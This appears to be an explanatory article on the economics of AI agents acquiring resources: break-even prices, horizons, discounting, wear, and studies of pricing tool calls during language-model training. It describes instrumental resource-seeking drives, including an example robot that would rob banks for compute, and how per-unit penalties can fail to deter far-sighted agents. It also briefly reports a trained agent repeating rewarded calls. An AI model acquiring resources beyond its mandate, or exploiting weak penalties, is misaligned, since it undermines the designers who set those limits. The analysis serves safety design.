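# Resource acquisition as investment: when future returns outweigh a per-unit price

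## The decision to pay for a resource

Resource acquisition means obtaining things that will be useful later, such as computing power, access to software tools, money or machines. Resources usually cost something. Whether an artificial agent, a system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts, will pay for one depends on the price, what the resource brings in afterwards, and how much of the future the agent takes into account. Designers can set the price themselves by deducting something from the agent's score each time it acquires a resource, in the hope that it will acquire fewer.

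### Reward, price and instrumental value

Models of such agents divide time into steps. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward, a positive or negative score that does not imply pleasure. An agent that maximises total reward chooses the course of action with the highest sum of rewards over all the steps it takes into account, so it will accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

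Some designers write a planner, a program that predicts the results of various plans, adds up the predicted rewards and carries out the plan with the highest total. Others use reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by more reward become more frequent. A planner maximises the total as well as its predictions allow, but a trained system may not. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that training a system with reward does not establish that it explicitly maximises that reward in use. The arithmetic of buying describes an ideal maximiser, and only experiments can settle how closely a trained system follows that arithmetic.

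Training usually proceeds in episodes, each of which is one complete run of a task. Rewards that come after an episode ends do not count towards actions taken during it. If episodes last 200 steps, any benefit a purchase would have brought after step 200 does not affect what the agent learns.

A resource is anything the agent can acquire and use later. In the simplest pricing scheme, the designer deducts a fixed amount of reward, the one-off price *c*, for each unit the agent acquires. This charge is linear, so the total for ten units is ten times the charge for one. The designer can also deduct a holding charge, *h*, from the reward at every step for each unit the agent keeps.

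Costs that no designer chose, such as money spent or time lost, fit the same scheme once somebody has converted them into reward, which takes some thought. In *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical work from Google DeepMind on the computing effort behind achievements, Peter Sunehag (2026) compares plans by four costs over a run of future tasks: information from outside, the work of acquiring components, the work of doing the tasks and keeping the system in order, and the storage the system occupies. One plan may need less work but more storage than another, so he multiplies each cost by a weight that puts all four on a common scale. Until someone chooses the weights, it may be impossible to say which plan has the lower total cost.

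Philosophers separate an agent's final goals, which it values for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Sienicki and Sienicki define an action as instrumentally valuable when it improves the expected outcome by whatever standard the agent uses to choose. Most resources have only instrumental value to an agent. A machine in a rack earns no reward itself, so an agent pays for it because of its effect on later rewards.

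### A server at 20 units

Suppose an agent runs a computing service and loses some reward at every step because its users have to wait. One more server would cost 20 units of reward, once, and would reduce the loss by 0.5 at every step, starting with the step of purchase. This reduction is the benefit per step, *b*. After 10 steps, the agent has recovered 5 units. After 40, it has recovered all 20, and each later step adds 0.5 to its net gain.

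Whether the agent should buy the server depends on its horizon, *n*, the number of future steps whose rewards it takes into account. If it counts 30 steps, the server saves it 15 units but the price is 20, so it would lose 5 by buying and declines. If it counts 1,000 steps, the same server at the same price saves it 500, so it buys and gains 480. In neither case does the agent value servers for their own sake.

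The break-even price, *c\**, is the highest one-off price at which buying does not lower the agent's total reward. It is 15 for an agent that counts reward over 30 steps and 500 for one that counts it over 1,000. A price of 20 is therefore enough to deter the short-horizon agent, but deterring the other would take a price above 500. A designer who watched only the short-horizon agent turn the server down at 20 might well conclude, wrongly, that this price would deter both.

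The timing of a purchase also matters, because fewer steps remain as an episode goes on. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent counts all of them. If it buys at the first step, it saves 50 and comes out 30 ahead. If it waits until step 61, only 40 steps remain and it breaks even. At step 81 it would lose 10. Each step of delay forfeits half a unit, so an agent that is going to buy does best to buy at once. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2013) made the general point that systems will prefer to acquire resources quickly because they can then use them for longer. He added a motive absent from the server example, which is to acquire resources before others do.

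A per-unit price does not by itself limit how many units the agent buys. If every additional server saves another 0.5 per step, each one saves 500 over 1,000 steps, a net gain of 480 after its price of 20, so the agent buys as many as the seller has. Usually, though, later servers reduce waiting less than the first, and the agent stops buying when the next one would save less than 20 over the horizon.

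A holding charge, unlike the purchase price, reduces the benefit at each step. If the designer adds a charge of 0.1 per step to the price of 20, the server yields a net 0.4 per step and takes 50 steps to pay for itself instead of 40.

Many agents count the whole future but give less weight to later rewards, rather than ignoring everything after a fixed number of steps such as 30 or 1,000. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the server's saving of 0.5 per step counts in full at the step of purchase, as 0.45 one step later, and as about 0.06 after twenty steps. Even an endless run of these savings adds up to only 5 units, so an agent with this discount factor would refuse to pay 20 for the server even if it could never break down.

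Those 5 units equal ten savings at full weight, so the agent's effective horizon is ten steps. In general, the effective horizon is 1/(1−γ). The present-value factor, *A*, is the sum of the weights on all the steps that count, and the break-even price is *b* times *A*. Without discounting, *A* is the number of steps, *n*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same effect in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he listed a very high discount rate, which strongly discourages investment, among the reasons why even an all-powerful agent might leave a technology undeveloped.

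### How a unit can pay

The server repays its price by lowering later costs. Sunehag analyses the same kind of trade-off for computing work: a component saves a fixed amount of work at each of several future stages, and the designer compares the total saving with the work needed to acquire and maintain the component. He notes that a plan that uses less work on the current task can require more over the full sequence. One of his examples of a resource is the chess endgame table, a store of worked-out results for positions with few pieces. Building such a table is a different task from consulting it during a game, and a program that only played many games would be slow to produce one. A program has little reason to build a table for a single game, but if it will play for years, it can spread the work over thousands of endings.

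A unit can also be worth buying because it raises the chance of success. Suppose an agent attempts one task per step and earns a reward of 50 for each success. A better testing tool that raises its success rate from 60 to 61 per cent adds an average of 0.5 to its reward per step. This is the same as the server adds, although the tool makes no difference on most steps. An agent that adds up expected rewards (each possible reward multiplied by its probability) should pay the same price for either.

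The remaining way is to make further acquisition possible, as investable money does, or a machine that builds machines. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives the example of solar panels, which take energy to produce but later return more than they took. An agent could put the surplus into more panels. The growth rate, *g*, is the number of further units that each unit lets the agent acquire per step, so a machine that can build one copy of itself every ten steps has a growth rate of 0.1. Bostrom's extreme example is a space probe that reproduces itself from the materials it finds. He observes that an agent could colonise much of the observable universe by building and launching just one working probe. The return on that first probe includes whatever all its descendants bring in.

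A single purchase may benefit the agent in more than one of these ways. Extra computing power can shorten a queue, improve the agent's chance of solving a hard problem, and help it earn money to buy more computing power. An estimate of the break-even price based only on the shorter queue will be too low.

### Why designers charge for resources

Concern about AI systems that gather resources goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is the drive to acquire resources. Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. More computing power would help it, as would money for chess books and tutors, and nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks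 to get them. Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims make a wide range of final goals easier to achieve in a wide range of situations.

Critics have questioned whether agents are likely to pursue something just because it is useful to them. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, remarks that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. His scruples act like a very high price on robbery, but not on other ways of getting money, such as earning a salary. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals,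 but doubts that it predicts much, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing the agent's goals.

These are good objections to a forecast about AI systems in general. They apply less to the narrower problem of the server, where the designer knows what earns the agent points and can work out what a unit would add. There, it is enough that this agent gets something back from what it buys in this task.

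Cost was part of the argument early on. Bostrom allows that agents without cheap ways to acquire resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often find it not cost-effective to invest in getting more. He also describes an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips, which could make them and then keep acquiring resources without limit to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking costs the agent nothing and it has nothing better to do, even a benefit close to zero is reason enough to continue.

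Sienicki and Sienicki prove a limited version of the same point. If an agent gains new options for free, and its old options remain available and keep their value, the best result it can achieve cannot get worse, so it has no reason to refuse. They add that real acquisition takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response from others, and the decision to acquire should account for all of these.

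The natural remedy is to add the missing penalty for acquiring resources. Omohundro thought that designers would have to counter the drives with additional terms in the system's goals, alongside laws and enforcement, and a fixed deduction for each unit acquired is about the simplest such term. It should work well against the paperclip agent. The value of another check keeps falling, so even a small deduction will soon exceed it, and the agent will stop acquiring resources.

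The server is a harder case because its savings do not dwindle in this way. They continue at the same rate for as long as it runs, so an agent that looks further ahead counts more of them. A designer who wants to discourage buying therefore needs to know the price at which the agent stops buying, and whether that price changes as the horizon lengthens. Without discounting, the stopping price for the server rises by half a unit with each step added to the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, it never exceeds 5.

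## What one unit returns: saved costs and better odds of success

The server example assumed a benefit of 0.5 per step. In practice, someone has to estimate the benefit, and an estimate that is double the true value also doubles the break-even price. How to estimate it depends on whether the resource lowers the cost of work or makes success more likely.

### Saved costs

When a resource saves costs, its benefit per step is the saving per use multiplied by the number of uses per step. Suppose the server's users send ten requests per step, and the extra capacity cuts the reward lost to waiting by 0.05 per request. The benefit is then 0.5 per step. If traffic fell to five requests per step, the benefit would halve to 0.25, and recovering the server's price of 20 would take 80 steps instead of 40.

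The saving per use depends on what the agent would have done without the unit. If it could rent equally good capacity for 0.02 per request, owning the server would save only that rent, or 0.2 per step, and the server would take 100 steps to pay for itself. Running costs, such as electricity, reduce the benefit just as a holding charge does.

The timing of the measurement also matters. A server might save nothing in three quiet steps and 2 units in the busy step that follows, an average of 0.5 per step. A designer who measured only the quiet steps would conclude that the server was worthless and that any price would deter the agent.

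### Better odds

Now suppose the agent has one attempt at a task, earns *R* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and succeeds with probability *p*. Its expected reward is *pR*. A tool that raises the probability by Δ*p* and costs *c* changes this to (*p* + Δ*p*)*R* − *c*, so the agent gains by buying if

*c* < Δ*p* × *R*.

If success earns a reward of 50, paying 20 for a tool to use in a single attempt is worthwhile only if the tool raises the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points. The testing tool from the earlier example raises it by one point, so it is worth only 0.5 per attempt. If the agent keeps the tool for *m* later attempts and counts them all equally, the most worth paying is *m* × Δ*p* × *R*, where Δ*p* is the increase in the chance of success and *R* is the reward. At a price of 20, the testing tool then breaks even at 40 attempts, as the server does at 40 steps.

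The tool is worth more if each failure also brings a deduction of *F*. A higher chance of success then raises the expected gain from *R* and lowers the expected loss from *F*, so the limit for one attempt becomes Δ*p* × (*R* + *F*).

An agent's existing success rate also limits what any tool can be worth to it. An agent that already succeeds 95 per cent of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, so with a reward of 50, it has no reason to pay more than 2.5 per attempt.

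Valuing a tool takes more care when it works only in combination with others. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how many tools to give an agent before it starts a task. They prove that when the only choice is between stopping and adding one more tool, the tool is worth adding if the rise in expected task value, divided by the tool's cost, is at least the price of a unit of cost. This is the condition above in different notation. But when a task succeeds only if every required tool is present, the rise in value equals the probability that this tool completes the set.

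Suppose a task worth 50 needs both a search engine and a calculator, each priced at 20. Either one alone adds nothing, so an agent that considered them one at a time would refuse both. Together they return 50 for a price of 40. An agent that plans ahead will buy the pair at any price below 25 each, though a designer who tested each tool separately would put its break-even price at zero. Feng and colleagues address this by training a program to compare stopping now with the best result available from any longer list of tools. In a trial on retail customer-service tasks, the program reduced the number of information-gathering tools offered to the agent from 7 to 4.4, with a similar rate of success.

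### Tasks in which every step must succeed

Many tasks are long chains of steps in which one mistake ruins the whole. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, a task of *L* steps succeeds with probability *q^L*. If a tool halves the rate of mistakes by raising the reliability of each step from 0.99 to 0.995, the increase in the chance of finishing depends on the length of the task.

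| Steps in the task | Success at 0.99 per step | Success at 0.995 per step | Gain | Value of the tool if success earns 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.047 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.606 | 0.240 | 24.0 |
| 138 | 0.250 | 0.501 | 0.251 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.7 |

The agent nearly always succeeds on a short task without the tool and nearly always fails on a very long one even with it. The gain is largest near 138 steps, where the tool raises the chance of success from about a quarter to about a half, and it shrinks as tasks get shorter or longer than that. If the tool costs 20 and success is worth 100, the agent should buy it only for tasks of between 65 and 257 steps.

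This is consistent with *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which argues that a small improvement in step accuracy can greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. Both results come from the same formula. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and at 99.5 per cent the figure doubles to 138. That is a large improvement for someone who can choose the length of the task, but it is of little use to an agent that has one attempt at a task of 1,000 steps.

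Both calculations assume that reliability stays constant throughout the task and that the agent never repairs a mistake. An agent that catches some of its own errors would have a better chance on long tasks, and the gain from the tool would peak at a longer task length. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, also cite evidence that mistakes make later ones more likely when they remain in the text a model is working from.

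The result changes if the agent can start again after a failure. Siraj and Barbati compare two models on a 20-step task, one with a reliability of 0.95 per step and the other 0.99. The first succeeds on about 36 per cent of attempts and the second on about 82 per cent, so they need an average of 2.8 and 1.2 attempts per success. If the less reliable model uses a tenth of the energy per call, it uses about a quarter of the energy per completed task. At 60 steps, it uses more energy per completed task than the other model. In their pilot with 15 language models, one with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) used almost four times as much energy per completed 100-step task as one with 8 billion.

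The tool that halves the rate of mistakes becomes valuable again at 1,000 steps if the agent can retry. Suppose each attempt costs 0.5 and success earns 100. With the tool, the agent needs about 150 attempts on average, so it spends 75 and keeps 25. Without the tool, it would need about 23,000 attempts, so it does better not to start. The tool is therefore worth 25 to this agent, but less than 1 to an agent that has only one attempt.

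A tool's value always increases with the number of attempts it can be used in, because each attempt adds another Δ*p* × *R*. Adding steps to each attempt, however, changes Δ*p* itself, so it may increase or reduce the tool's value.

### Need, usefulness and affordability

An agent can apply the condition only if it can roughly estimate Δ*p*. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, face this decision whenever they could call a tool. To call a tool, the model writes a request, such as a web search or a calculation, and other software carries it out and returns the result as text. Each call is a resource that the model acquires and uses once, so its price and benefit usually fall within the same task.

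*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision into need, usefulness and affordability. A model needs help if it cannot answer acceptably alone. A call is useful if it improves the answer, and affordable if the improvement justifies the cost. When a model can make only a limited number of calls, it should use them where they improve the answer most. The less help a model needs, the less a call can improve its answer, just as an agent with a 95 per cent success rate can gain at most 5 percentage points.

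To measure these quantities, Wu and colleagues ran seven models without a tool, with a compulsory tool call, and with the choice of whether to call it. In one task the models had to describe 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real conversations, with web search as the tool. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, described 350 of them poorly or only partly well by itself, and searching improved 44 per cent of those descriptions. It described the other 150 well, but searching made 32 per cent of those descriptions worse, so a call can have a negative value even when it is free.

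The models were often bad at choosing when to search. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching and 0.86 when it always searched. It would have scored 0.94 by searching only on the 39 per cent of questions where it helped. When it could choose, it searched on 32 per cent, close to the right number but on the wrong questions, and still scored 0.85. Mistral 3.1 24B never searched, although always searching would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83, and Llama 3.2 3B searched every time. No model could close the whole gap to 0.94, because that score depends on knowing beforehand what each search will return.

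In most cases, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity predicted its need for help more accurately than the model's own statements did. Predicting whether a tool call would be useful was harder, because that also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. A higher price on every call would make such a model search less without improving its choice of when to search, unless training under that price also taught it which calls are worth making.

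### Training with a price on each call

A small experiment shows that this can happen. In *Learning When to Use Tools*, Srinivasan trained a network of about 6,000 parameters, far smaller than any language model, in an artificial setting where the gain from each tool was known. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. Without tools, the network had a 0.9 chance of answering an easy task correctly, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.1 for a hard one. The right tools raised each chance to about 1, so they added about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to the expected reward. About three tasks in ten needed two calls, which doubled the price of solving them. The table gives the average number of calls per task after training.

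| Price per call | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | Accuracy over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 0.998 |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 0.982 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.975 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.925 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.727 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.535 |

The agent gave up calls in the order that the condition predicts, and its average number of calls was also close to the prediction. At a price of 0.30 per call, one call on a medium task is worth making, but two are not, because they cost 0.60 for a gain of 0.5. An ideal agent would therefore use tools only on the 70% of medium tasks that need one call, averaging 0.7 calls per medium task. The trained agent averaged 0.71. On hard tasks at a price of 0.50, the same reasoning gives 0.7, and the agent averaged 0.68.

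In another version, no task could succeed without a tool, and one correct call was enough. Prices up to 0.5 did not change the number of calls, and the agent stopped calling tools only at 1.0, when the price of a call equalled the reward for success. Srinivasan also tried giving the agent a reward of 0.1 for each call to a suitable tool. It learned to repeat such calls and made 8.1 per task, although about one was enough.

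Language models are harder to train this way, partly because nobody sets the gains in advance. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model make several attempts at the same question and scores each one. It then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If attempts with a tool call score below average, the model learns to call tools less often.

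Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*, work out when this will happen. Their agent answers questions about live video. It can answer at once, zoom in, look up earlier events or wait for more footage, and every option except answering at once carries a price. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses η. Compared with guessing, a call that raises accuracy by Δ*p* gains Δ*p* × (1 + η) and loses its price. If *c* is the lowest price of any tool, then every tool earns less on average than guessing whenever the largest gain in accuracy from any of them is below

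*c* / (1 + η).

This is the earlier condition with a deduction for failure. Under the proposition, GRPO will also then, on average, push the model towards guessing and away from tools as a group. The proposition assumes that answers are either right or wrong, every tool has a positive price, and useful calls earn no separate reward. The gains are averages over the training questions, so a tool that helps a lot on a few questions can still fail the test if the model also calls it on many where it makes no difference.

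In the training by Li and colleagues, η was 0.5 and the highest possible price of a call was 0.03, so the threshold was at most 2 percentage points of accuracy. They also gave a separate reward for calls whose results made the correct answer more likely, and tested training without it. Without this reward, the smaller of two models did not zoom in on any questions, compared with 12 per cent with it, and overall accuracy was 57.8 instead of 62.6 per cent. The larger model zoomed in on 15 per cent of questions instead of 26 per cent. These results are consistent with the proposition but do not isolate the effect of the price, which stayed the same throughout. The smaller model had also zoomed in on only 0.06 per cent of questions before this training, so it may have failed to take up the tool rather than abandoned it.

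In other experiments, language models did not make tool calls that would have been worth their price. In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions in 22 languages, with a translation tool it could call up to twice. When calls were free, the model scored 76.0 per cent on general questions in languages with little training data, such as Hausa and Quechua. With a flat price of 0.1 per call, it almost stopped translating and scored 48.7 per cent, slightly below its score before training. Given a reward of 1 for a correct answer, translation was worth about 0.27 on average, so an ideal maximiser would have paid the 0.2 for two calls.

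Varying the strength of the penalty did not help. Jayarao and colleagues attribute the failure to lucky guesses. An attempt that happens to be correct without translation scores higher than one that is correct with it, so training reinforces guessing and the model calls the translation tool less and less. Their remedy is a gate that applies the penalty only when enough of the attempts without a call were correct, which suggests that the model doesn't need the tool. The penalty then applies mostly to languages the model already handles well. With the gate, the model scored 74.5 per cent on the same questions. In languages with plenty of data, such as French, the flat penalty did no harm. The model scored 82.0 with almost no translation, compared with 80.7 with the gate.

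*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) varies the penalty more gradually, in proportion to the share of attempts that succeed. If nine attempts in ten fail, extra calls receive a tenth of the full penalty. Across three models, the method cut average tool calls by 18 to 25 per cent and improved performance by 7 to 10 per cent. However, it was compared with training that did not penalise calls, and it included other changes, so the results do not show how much better a graduated penalty is than a flat one.

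In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) report the most complete loss of tool use. They trained models of three sizes with OTC-PO, an existing method that rewards a model for answering correctly with few calls. It compares each attempt with the successful attempt in the same group that used the fewest calls, so the standard, unlike a fixed price, becomes stricter as the model learns to call less. In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after 300 training steps. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not collapse. When the researchers trained the largest model for 1,000 steps, it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training tasks fell as well.

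When no attempt in a group makes a call, GRPO has no attempt with calls to compare against. Training then gives no information about what a call would have earned, so lowering the penalty per call may not bring the calls back. Ye and colleagues therefore add to each group a recorded attempt that solved the task with tools. They also set a budget of calls for each task before training, so that the standard cannot tighten. Near the budget, one more call takes away about 17 per cent of the reward for success on a task that needs three calls and 10 per cent on one that needs five. An attempt that gathers none of the necessary evidence receives the same penalty as one that uses its whole budget.

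With these changes, the largest model settled at about three calls per attempt. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need several steps and tools, its success rate rose from 51.3 per cent with 10.7 calls per question before training to 57.4 per cent with 5.2 calls after. A price can improve results when many of the original calls were wasteful. In a sample of attempts by two of the untrained models, 68 per cent of calls could have been removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer.

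Calls can fall to zero even when the price is not too high. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes small models that kept at least some of their ability to use tools but stopped making valid calls because they began to garble the special markers that open and close a request. Training on examples of correct tool use beforehand made this collapse less likely. A designer who sees calls disappear should therefore read some of the attempts before concluding that the price was too high.

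### The cost of a call after it returns

The price of a tool call may leave out much of the processing it causes. A tool's result usually stays in the model's context, the text the model processes each time it acts. Ye and colleagues point out that the model therefore processes the result again on every later turn. Their untrained model with 9 billion parameters made about eight calls per GAIA question. The results came to 13,100 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, but the model processed 104,400 tokens over the whole task, including the instructions, the question and its own earlier messages.

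Results averaged about 1,600 tokens. A result that arrives with eight turns left adds about 12,800 tokens of processing. The full cost of a call is therefore its listed price plus a further amount for each remaining turn. If the listed price is 0.1 and each later turn costs 0.02, a call with ten turns left costs 0.3, while the same call just before the final answer costs 0.12. For the same reason, removing calls cuts tokens by a larger percentage than it cuts calls. The version of the trained model that used the fewest tools made 59 per cent fewer calls and processed 67 per cent fewer tokens.

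Whether the agent takes the extra cost into account depends on the reward. If the designer deducts only the listed price, the operator pays for the additional processing and the agent has no reason to avoid it. In the example, the agent would make a call worth 0.2 to it, even though the full cost is 0.3. Deducting a charge for every token processed would correct this, because each result would then keep reducing the agent's reward until the task ended or something removed the text from its context.

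## Adding up returns over the horizon

The server keeps reducing later costs, unlike a search result left in a model's context, which keeps adding to them. The agent has to add up the savings over its horizon to decide what the server is worth.

### The break-even price

An agent that buys a unit now pays *c* and gains *b* at each of the *n* steps within its horizon, starting with the step of purchase. The first benefit has a weight of 1, the second a weight of γ, the third γ², and so on. The present-value factor is the sum of these weights:

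*A* = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1).

Multiplying both sides by γ moves every term along by one place:

γ*A* = γ + γ² + γ³ + … + γ^n.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes everything except the 1 at the start and the γ^n at the end, so *A*(1 − γ) = 1 − γ^n. Dividing by 1 − γ gives *A*, and multiplying by *b* gives the break-even price:

*c\** = *b*(1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ).

Without discounting, this formula would divide by zero, but the original sum still gives *A* = *n*.

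Authors differ on whether to discount the first reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it in full, while Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) discount it in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. They point out that the extra discount doesn't change which plan is best, because it multiplies every plan's total by the same amount. It would matter if someone applied it to the benefits but not the price.

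A delay before the benefits start lowers the break-even price. If a unit takes *d* steps to arrive, the price is multiplied by γ^d. With an endless horizon and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the server is worth 50 if it works at once and about 30 if installation takes 50 steps. With γ at 0.9, the same delay cuts its value from 5 to 0.03.

The table gives the server's break-even price when it starts work at once.

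| Discount factor | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Endless horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 5.0 | 47.6 | 316.2 | 500 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 5 | 50 | 500 | no limit |

When the horizon is short compared with 1/(1−γ), discounting hardly matters and the break-even price rises almost in proportion to the number of steps. When the horizon is much longer, γ^n is close to zero and the price levels off at *b*/(1−γ). Going from 1,000 steps to an endless horizon adds almost nothing to the break-even price when γ is 0.99, but adds 184 when γ is 0.999. For a server that never wears out, the agent is willing to pay ten times as much at 0.999 as at 0.99, even though a designer might regard the two discount factors as nearly the same.

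The break-even price levels off gradually, reaching about 63 per cent of its ceiling when the horizon equals the effective horizon and 95 per cent at three times that length. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* also measures foresight by the number of steps needed to cover half the total weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 69 steps, whereas the effective horizon is 100.

Neither number is a cut-off. At a discount factor of 0.99, the savings after step 100 account for 18 of the server's 50 units of value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses the effective horizon as a planning horizon and suggests that an agent almost ignores the rewards beyond it. That is too strong for an ideal maximiser deciding on a purchase. Whether trained agents look beyond the effective horizon is a separate, experimental question.

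### How long the server takes to pay for itself

Discounting lengthens the server's payback time of 40 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the weighted savings reach its price of 20 when

0.5(1 − 0.99^n) / 0.01 = 20,

which means that 0.99^n has fallen to 0.6. That happens just before step 51, so payback takes 51 steps. It takes 80 steps at 0.98 and 133 at 0.976. At 0.975, the ceiling *b*/(1−γ) is exactly 20, so the savings get ever closer to the price without reaching it in any finite number of steps. This is the server's break-even discount factor. Below it, an agent should refuse the server at a price of 20 however long it expects to run.

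Investors usually express the discount factor as an interest rate. Allamigeon and colleagues give the conversion γ = 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the interest rate per step, so a discount factor of 0.975 corresponds to about 2.6 per cent. If the price and the savings were in money, a firm that could earn 3 per cent per step elsewhere would do better to invest its 20 there.

The horizon implied by a discount factor depends on the length of a step. Suppose a designer shortens the step from an hour to a minute but leaves the discount factor at 0.99. The effective horizon drops from 100 hours to 100 minutes. The saving per step also drops from 0.5 to a sixtieth of that, so the server's break-even price falls from 50 to about 0.83. Between those two prices, the agent now refuses a server it would have bought before, although the server and its users are the same.

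With a constant discount factor and an endless horizon, the agent values a new server equally at every step, so if it refuses the server once, it will keep refusing until something else changes. This is not true of some other ways of discounting. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* considers weights that fall as a power of the time since the agent started, such as 1/*k*² for a reward at step *k*. The effective horizon then grows in proportion to the agent's age. The highest price the agent would accept for the server is about 0.8 at its first step, 20 at its fortieth and 50 at its hundredth. At a price of 20, it would refuse the server for the first 39 steps and then buy it, so a designer who saw only the refusals could easily conclude that the price worked.

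### Wear, breakdowns and shutdown

So far the server has worked perfectly for as long as the agent cared to look. Suppose instead that it loses a share δ of its usefulness at each step, so that after *k* steps it saves *b*(1 − δ)^k. Suppose also that the run continues from each step to the next with probability *q*, which makes the chance of its lasting *k* steps *q*^k. Putting in the discount factor, the benefit expected *k* steps from now adds

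*b* × γ^k × *q*^k × (1 − δ)^k = *b* × [γ*q*(1 − δ)]^k

to the value of the purchase. This has the same form as before, so the original formula still works with γ*q*(1 − δ) in place of γ.

Wear alone can therefore limit the total savings. If the agent does not discount and is certain to keep running, but the server loses 1 per cent of its usefulness per step, the savings add up to at most 0.5/0.01 = 50. Lengthening the horizon from a thousand steps to a million adds almost nothing, and a price above 50 deters every agent, however patient.

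A constant probability of sudden breakdown at each step has the same effect on expected savings as gradual wear. If the server instead works perfectly for a known number of steps and then stops, its savings add up over that lifetime or the horizon, whichever is shorter, so a server that lasts exactly 30 steps can save at most 15.

When small losses have different causes, the total loss per step is nearly their sum. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the run has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, and the server wears by 1 per cent per step. With any two of these, the server is worth about 25 and the agent buys it at a price of 20, but with all three it is worth only 16.8 and the agent refuses. A designer who considered only the discount factor would put the break-even price at 50.

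Many authors interpret discounting as a chance that the interaction will end. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats 1 − γ as the probability that it stops at the next step, so a discount factor of 1 − 1/*T* suits an agent that expects to run for about *T* steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows how to turn a discounted problem into an undiscounted one by adding a final state that the agent may enter at any step and cannot leave. Under this interpretation, a designer who includes the same risk in both γ and *q* counts it twice.

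*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process with hourly steps and a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. If the discount factor is the probability of surviving each hour, it is about 0.999998, which gives an effective horizon of roughly 491,000 hours. A device that saved 0.5 per hour and never wore out would be worth about 246,000. With wear of 1 per cent per hour, it would be worth 50.

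All these ceilings depend on the agent knowing the failure rate. Suppose it knows only that the rate averages 1 per cent per step, with very low rates more likely than high ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* derives the chance of survival when an agent's uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities. In the simplest case, the chance that the server still works after *t* steps is 1/(1 + *t*/100). After 1,000 steps this is about 9 per cent, compared with 0.005 per cent if the agent knows the rate is 1 per cent.

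The difference matters a great deal over long horizons. Without discounting or wear, the server with the known failure rate is never worth more than about 50. With the uncertain rate, it is worth about 120 over 1,000 steps and 231 over 10,000, and its value keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Over a long horizon, most of this value comes from the possibility that the agent bought a very durable server. If the agent is more certain of the rate, the value again has a limit, but one higher than 50. In the next simplest case, with the same average failure rate, that limit is about 100.

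### When almost any fixed price is worth paying

A sufficiently far-sighted agent will pay almost any fixed price for a useful resource if it pays only once and the benefit never falls below some amount *b* above zero. The formula shows that it should then accept any price up to *b* times its present-value factor. A price of a million deters it from buying the server only if that factor is below two million.

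So for every fixed price, there is a horizon long enough to justify paying it, but a given agent won't necessarily pay every price. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 looks far ahead by most standards, but it still refuses the server at a price of 501.

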